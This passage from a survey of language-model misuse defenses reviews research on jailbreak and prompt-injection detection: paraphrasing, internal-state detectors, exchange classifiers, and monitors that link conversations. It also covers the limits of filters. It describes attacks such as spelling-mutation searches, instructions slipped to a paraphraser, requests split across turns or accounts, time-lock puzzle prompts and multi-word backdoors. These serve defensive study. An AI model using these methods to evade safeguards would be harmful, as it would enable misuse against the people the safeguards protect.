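A much cruder search also helped. Shi and colleagues started from a simple injection for a different task, changed capital letters and dropped vowels at random, kept the best version, and repeated this for 100 steps. The success rate on conversations not used in the search rose from 4% to 32%. Small spelling changes can therefore strengthen an attack as well as get it past a list of trigger tokens.

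The researchers then used successful attacks as training data, another proposed use of a trigger repository. They had a model write thousands of variations on these attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. On 1,799 prompts with old triggers, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

New attacks against Gemini 2.5 gave very different results. The best TAP prompt succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task and 53.6% in a similar email task. The random-token attack, which had reached 98.6% in the calendar task on Gemini 2.0, failed completely. The 18% and 94.6% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average over many triggers and the second comes from the best one. Even so, Shi and colleagues write that the old triggers alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

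The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP did better in the calendar task. Adding the warning to the trained model reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar task to 6.2%, lower than with the warning or the training alone. Papers written mainly to defeat defenses also generally find that a defense that stops old attacks often fails when the attacker takes it into account.

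### Paraphrasing the input

Defenders can also use rewording, by having another language model paraphrase a prompt before it reaches the target model, to try to disrupt attacks that depend on exact tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* proposed this in 2023, when most attention was on attacks that used gibberish suffixes.

Paraphrasing the prompt works well against suffixes of random tokens when the search that produced them did not take the paraphraser into account. These suffixes have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. In tests by Kim and colleagues, paraphrasing stopped nearly all of them. In the Gemini tests, it cut the random-token attack's success rate from 98.6% to 17.6%. Adapting the attack to the paraphraser made it even less successful, at 4.8%.

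Readable attacks are harder to remove by paraphrasing, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a persuasive instruction. TAP succeeded 77.4% of the time against paraphrasing, and 95.2% when the attack was adapted to that defense. The paraphraser is also a language model that follows instructions, so an attacker can include instructions for it in the prompt. Kim and colleagues used this method to get suffixes through intact.

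Paraphrasing therefore works reasonably well alongside a collection of suffixes, but adds little to a collection of role-plays. It also requires an extra model call for every prompt and can damage harmless text, because a user who asks for help with a poem, a contract clause or a piece of code usually needs the model to see the exact words.

### Describing the technique instead of the wording

Another possible response is to store a description of each technique. An entry might cover any prompt that presents a harmful request as fiction, whatever its wording. A person or, more often, a language model then has to judge whether a new prompt fits the description.

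The simplest version puts a description of the attacks into the model's own prompt. In the Gemini tests, adapted attacks succeeded up to 98.4% of the time when the prompt gave a general explanation of injections with examples. A warning that told Gemini not to reveal private information, whatever the attack looked like, did far better. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to position, since the explanation came before the untrusted text and the warning came after it. But the contents also differed, so the test can't separate the two effects.

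A model that follows the warning strictly would also refuse legitimate requests, such as when a user wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent. The warning's success rate doesn't measure these refusals.

The most successful defense in those tests uses a second model to check, without any description of attacks, whether Gemini's response makes sense for the user's request. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini starts editing the calendar, the response doesn't fit the request. The second model receives only the request and the response, not the untrusted text, so the attacker has no direct way to instruct it.

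This idea relies on the response departing from the user's honest request, as it does in an injection. It doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, where the user wants the harmful answer and the response fits the request. The closest equivalent is a filter that judges whether the answer itself is harmful, which again requires defining what counts as harmful.

The request-swapping system of Piet and colleagues comes nearer to recognizing a technique, though only after the model has answered.

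### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also look for the attack technique inside the model. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a request's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents it). Many readable jailbreaks keep the goal and change only the framing.

They explain why this can work with a simple model of the decision to answer:

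value of answering = sum of (weight × (reward − penalty)) over all considerations

A request's goal determines its rewards and penalties, and its framing determines how much weight each gets. The model answers if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, a request scores +1 for usefulness and −1 for harm, and the threshold is 0. If the framing weights usefulness at 0.3 and harm at 0.7, the total is −0.4 and the model refuses. If a story about a film script changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total becomes +0.4 and the model answers, although the goal is the same. This picture is theoretical, and nobody has observed a model doing this calculation.

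The detector, called FrameShield, works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and others that share a framing but differ in goal. The full collection has 6,269 prompts.
2. The researchers train a small network to turn the model's internal state into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the framing numbers similar for prompts with the same framing, and does the same for goals.
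3. The framing numbers of about 1,200 harmless prompts serve as a reference.
4. The detector flags a new prompt if its framing is too unusual compared with the reference.

In tests on eight open models, the version of FrameShield that also selects the most useful layer was right 74% to 94% of the time. JBShield, an earlier method that also uses the model's internal state, was right 59% to 75% of the time. Farzam and colleagues tested both on the collection that supplied FrameShield's training data, which probably favors FrameShield. On the original PAIR jailbreaks they had built the collection from, a simpler version of FrameShield beat JBShield on three of four models.

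Farzam and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless prompts would exceed it. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, the detector's 81% accuracy on Vicuna-7B would mean that it caught about two thirds of the jailbreaks. Because it would flag so many harmless prompts, the detector would be better suited to selecting prompts for a second check than to blocking them.

The separation of goal and framing is also incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and differences in goal explained 18%. The detector may therefore react partly to the topic, as many ordinary detectors do. The researchers don't aim for complete separation, because some framings make sense only with certain goals.

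Training the network for a model with seven billion parameters takes a few hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the developer has to repeat it for each model. Using the detector requires access to the model's internal state, as does the attention-based defense of Ben-Tov and colleagues. The main experiments use attacks that nobody had adapted to FrameShield. An attacker with the model's weights could add the detector's score to the search, as Boreiko and colleagues did with perplexity.

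## What happens when no single token or message carries the trigger?

A filter that checks tokens or messages one at a time misses attacks whose pieces are each harmless alone. Defenses catch more of these attacks if they check the prompt and answer together, track a whole conversation, or link a user's conversations. But broader checks can also flag more harmless activity by mistake, and they require closer monitoring of users.

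### Three ways to spread an attack

Within one prompt, an attacker can scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long file of program code, and ask the model to put them together. The pieces can be everyday words. GCG suffixes also spread the trigger over several tokens, though to a lesser degree, since Mask-GCG found that most of a suffix's tokens contribute to the attack. But those tokens sit side by side and look odd.

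An attack can also build up over the turns of a conversation, as Crescendo does. According to Kumari, Microsoft said this technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Later messages can also depend on an earlier jailbreak. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) jailbroke 15 models from 2023 and 2024 and then asked follow-up questions, such as how one step of the answer affects the next. On average, the models gave harmful answers to between 53% and 65% of these questions, depending on the original attack. The same questions could appear in a conversation about baking, so they contain no tokens worth collecting. But the first message does contain a trigger, and a filter that catches it also prevents the harmful answers that would follow.

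The third option is to ask for each part of a task in a new conversation and assemble the results elsewhere. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, already divided into steps, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The success rate rose from 18.7% when one prompt contained all the steps to 26% over several turns and 37.4% in separate conversations. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did not become noticeably more vulnerable.

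Attackers can also divide the work between accounts or models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a weak model without safeguards split up questions, a stronger, guarded model answered the parts, and the weak model assembled the answers. The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that guarded models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% correctly when asked directly, but the two models together answered 51%.

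### Why judging single messages fails

Suppose that each attack message, taken alone, is distributed exactly like harmless messages. In other words, any given message m is equally likely to come from an attacker or an ordinary user. Let f(m) be the probability that a filter flags m. Then:

P(flag | attack) = Σ f(m) × P(m | attack) = Σ f(m) × P(m | harmless) = P(flag | harmless)

The filter's true positive rate therefore equals its false positive rate. If it flags 90% of attack messages, it also flags 90% of harmless ones. This is true of every f, so a longer blocklist or a better classifier can't help. Sending several messages doesn't make the attacker easier to detect either. At a flag rate of 1%, five attack messages receive 0.05 flags on average, as do five harmless ones.

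In the invented example below, the filter blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more.

| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| Summarize a company's public staff page | 0.08 |
| Draft a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice | 0.03 |
| Make the reminder sound like a sample email | 0.06 |
| Explain how suppliers announce a new bank account | 0.12 |
| Say when accounts departments are busiest | 0.05 |
| All five together | 0.93 |

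Together, the messages look like preparation for invoice fraud. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 would catch one of them, but it would also block every supplier who asks the same question. Adding up the scores doesn't work either. The five messages total only 0.34, while an office worker's 30 messages, at 0.05 each, total 1.5.

The assumption that no single token or message carries the trigger is sometimes nearly true. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do.

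The pieces often still differ from ordinary messages, though. Brown and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack message a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The split requests were harder to recognize, but still partly distinguishable from harmless messages. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting a task into more pieces made each piece look more harmless.

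A weaker form of the argument applies to such cases. If the two distributions overlap by 90%, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. The argument does not cover the model's answers, which may reveal more than the questions.

### Planted triggers with several parts

A backdoor can require several pieces to be present at once. For example, the four-word backdoor in *From Poisoned to Aware* does not activate on near misses.

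Trying each of 32,000 tokens alone won't find a trigger that requires four words in order. If each word is one token, there are about 10^18 possible sequences, and trying them all would take more than 30,000 years at a million trials per second. A search like GCG normally keeps small improvements, but if the training against near misses worked perfectly, three correct words would score no better than none.

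A captured prompt makes the job much easier. Deleting any of the four words disables the backdoor, so a deletion test finds them all. The defender can then block only prompts that contain all four. If each word appears independently in 1% of harmless prompts, blocking one word would stop 1% of those prompts, while blocking the combination would stop about one in 100 million. But a filter that checks each text separately will miss the combination if some of the words are in a retrieved document and others are in the user's message.

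### Reading the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem within a single exchange. Its 2025 classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, and testers got past them by scattering a request through a prompt or having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt.

The new "exchange classifier" checks the answer together with the prompt as the model generates it. Scattered pieces often become recognizable once the model starts to assemble them, and code words are easier to interpret next to the instructions that define them.

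To cut costs, the researchers added a probe that reads the protected model's internal state. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing similar classifiers, which can interrupt an answer.

Training the probe raises a problem that also affects conversations. Two exchanges can begin identically, although only one later becomes harmful. If the training labels apply to every token, the probe learns to give the shared beginning a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t by the probe's own score z (averaged over 16 tokens):

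weight at t = exp(z at t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the last one gets almost 99% of the weight. The harmless beginning gets so little that the probe is barely penalized for scoring it as harmless.

Anthropic tested the systems by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

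| System | Extra computation, relative to older system | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the evidence of better protection is weaker than the rates suggest. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, so finding only one could be luck. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

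The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 500 refusals per million requests, but nobody knows how many of those were attacks.

Disguising a request also tends to make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that impair the model less.

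### Following a whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations with an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. The set includes 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. It also includes prompt injections delivered through a tool's output.

The researchers measured whether a monitor flagged an attack and when it did so. They counted a flag as on time if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that completed the attacker's goal. The table shows results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. Both percentage columns are for a false positive rate of at most 10%.

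| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split requests | Split requests flagged | Flagged on time | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation | Combined intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation | Agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | The quotes | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

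The monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of split requests, because at some point the agent has to do something harmful. Reading the whole conversation raised that share to about 95%. Judging the agent's action worked on both split requests and injections, while judging the combined intent of the tasks, which researchers had proposed in 2025 for split requests, was close to chance on injections.

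Most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. Early flags may not matter to a defender who only wants to stop the attack, since the false positive limit already covers harmless conversations. They matter more if the provider treats a flag as proof of the user's intent.

Because attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking. Rereading the whole conversation at each turn also takes a lot of compute. For 70 messages of equal length, the monitor would process 2,485 messages' worth of text instead of 70, unless the software reuses earlier computation.

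The conversations are synthetic, and one Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues note that good results on this fixed set don't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Linking separate conversations

If the pieces of an attack are in different conversations, the provider has to connect them, usually through the user's account. Brown and colleagues first tried checking a user's most recent prompts, fewer than 100 at a time. An attacker could defeat this by sending enough harmless prompts that the harmful ones were no longer among those checked.

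They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Besides scoring each prompt individually, the method needs one extra model call per new prompt. Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably.

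Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, stores a checklist instead of prompts. Experts break each kind of attack into components, such as a login form and code for sending email. For each conversation, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components appear in it. Magnet combines the marked components across all of a user's conversations and flags the user if they make up a large enough share of any attack. Repeated requests and harmless conversations add nothing to the total.

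The researchers compared three detectors on a balanced set of 336 cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Linking conversations clearly helped, but Magnet detected only about five more attacks than the 20-message method. In another test, the researchers repeated one harmful conversation 25 times to crowd out the others. The 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

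Precision would be much lower in ordinary use. Judging by the figures, Magnet wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless cases, some of which were failed attacks. At 3.6%, a service with a million users, 1,000 of them attackers, would catch 750 of the attackers and wrongly flag about 36,000 other people.

False alarms could also increase over time, because Magnet never removes a component. Suppose an attack has four components, and an honest web developer has a 10% chance of needing each one in a given month. The chance that Magnet has collected all four from that developer is 0.01% after one month but about 72% after two years.

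Magnet also has some of the limits of a blocklist, because it can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) instead proposes searching a large bank of past queries for related ones and classifying them together. The paper presents this search as a way to recover the user's intent, but not as a complete safeguard.

### What theory rules out

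*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior is permitted. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A cautious filter can also reject any program it can't verify, though it will then block useful ones.

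Another of their results applies to text of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. For any permitted answer, some reversible code turns a forbidden answer into it. A user who knows the code can recover the forbidden answer, so the filter should have blocked the permitted one too. Repeating this argument leaves only two consistent rules, to permit everything or to permit nothing.

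This result assumes that the model can apply the code accurately and that the filter doesn't know which code the user has. It also treats an answer as forbidden if it could be a disguised harmful one, while a practical filter only has to estimate how likely that is. An exchange classifier has an advantage because it may see the user explain the code in the prompt.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted parts in separate conversations and assembles a forbidden whole. The user has to know, or learn from the model, how the parts fit together. A service could prevent this by allowing only approved inputs and outputs, but that would make the service much less useful. The researchers recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

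Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that have much less computing time than the model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle.
2. The puzzle's digits determine the random choices in writing an ordinary-looking prompt.
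3. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The single-message argument therefore applies to every such filter, even though one prompt contains the whole attack.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that there are many possible harmless prompts, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also shows only that some model of this kind exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. In a variant closer to a planted backdoor, the model and attacker share a secret key, and no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognize the attack, even if it runs longer than the model.

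They prove a similar limit for answer filters, but only for cases where it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. This is a convincing reason not to treat filters as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that they fail on most models or attacks. The proofs also don't rule out defenses that read the model's internal state, as Anthropic's probe does, or that use as much computation as the model.

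### The privacy cost of linking conversations

The user monitoring that Glukhov and colleagues recommend requires providers to keep records on every user. Brown and colleagues' method stores the prompts that look worst, which may include an honest user's questions about drugs, illness or violence. Magnet could store only its checklist, but that would still be a lasting record of what each person might be able to do.

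Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance and warn that they wrongly flag some people. In one test, the agent refused as soon as a request became harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most models. If a provider sent every flag to human reviewers, they would read many conversations in which the model had already prevented the harm.

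An attacker can avoid account-based monitoring by opening several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking users by payment method, device or IP address instead, but people in the same household or office may share an IP address. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks, like those banks use. These would make new accounts harder to obtain, but honest users would lose some anonymity.

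Account monitoring can still help against attackers who don't take these precautions. Brown and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. But if attackers spread their requests over several companies' models, those companies would have to share user information to see the whole pattern.

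With so many false alarms, linking conversations is easier to justify for a few very serious harms, such as biological weapons, than for everything a provider forbids. Deleting records after a few months would protect privacy and stop Magnet's checklists from growing indefinitely, but a patient attacker could wait until the earlier records are gone.
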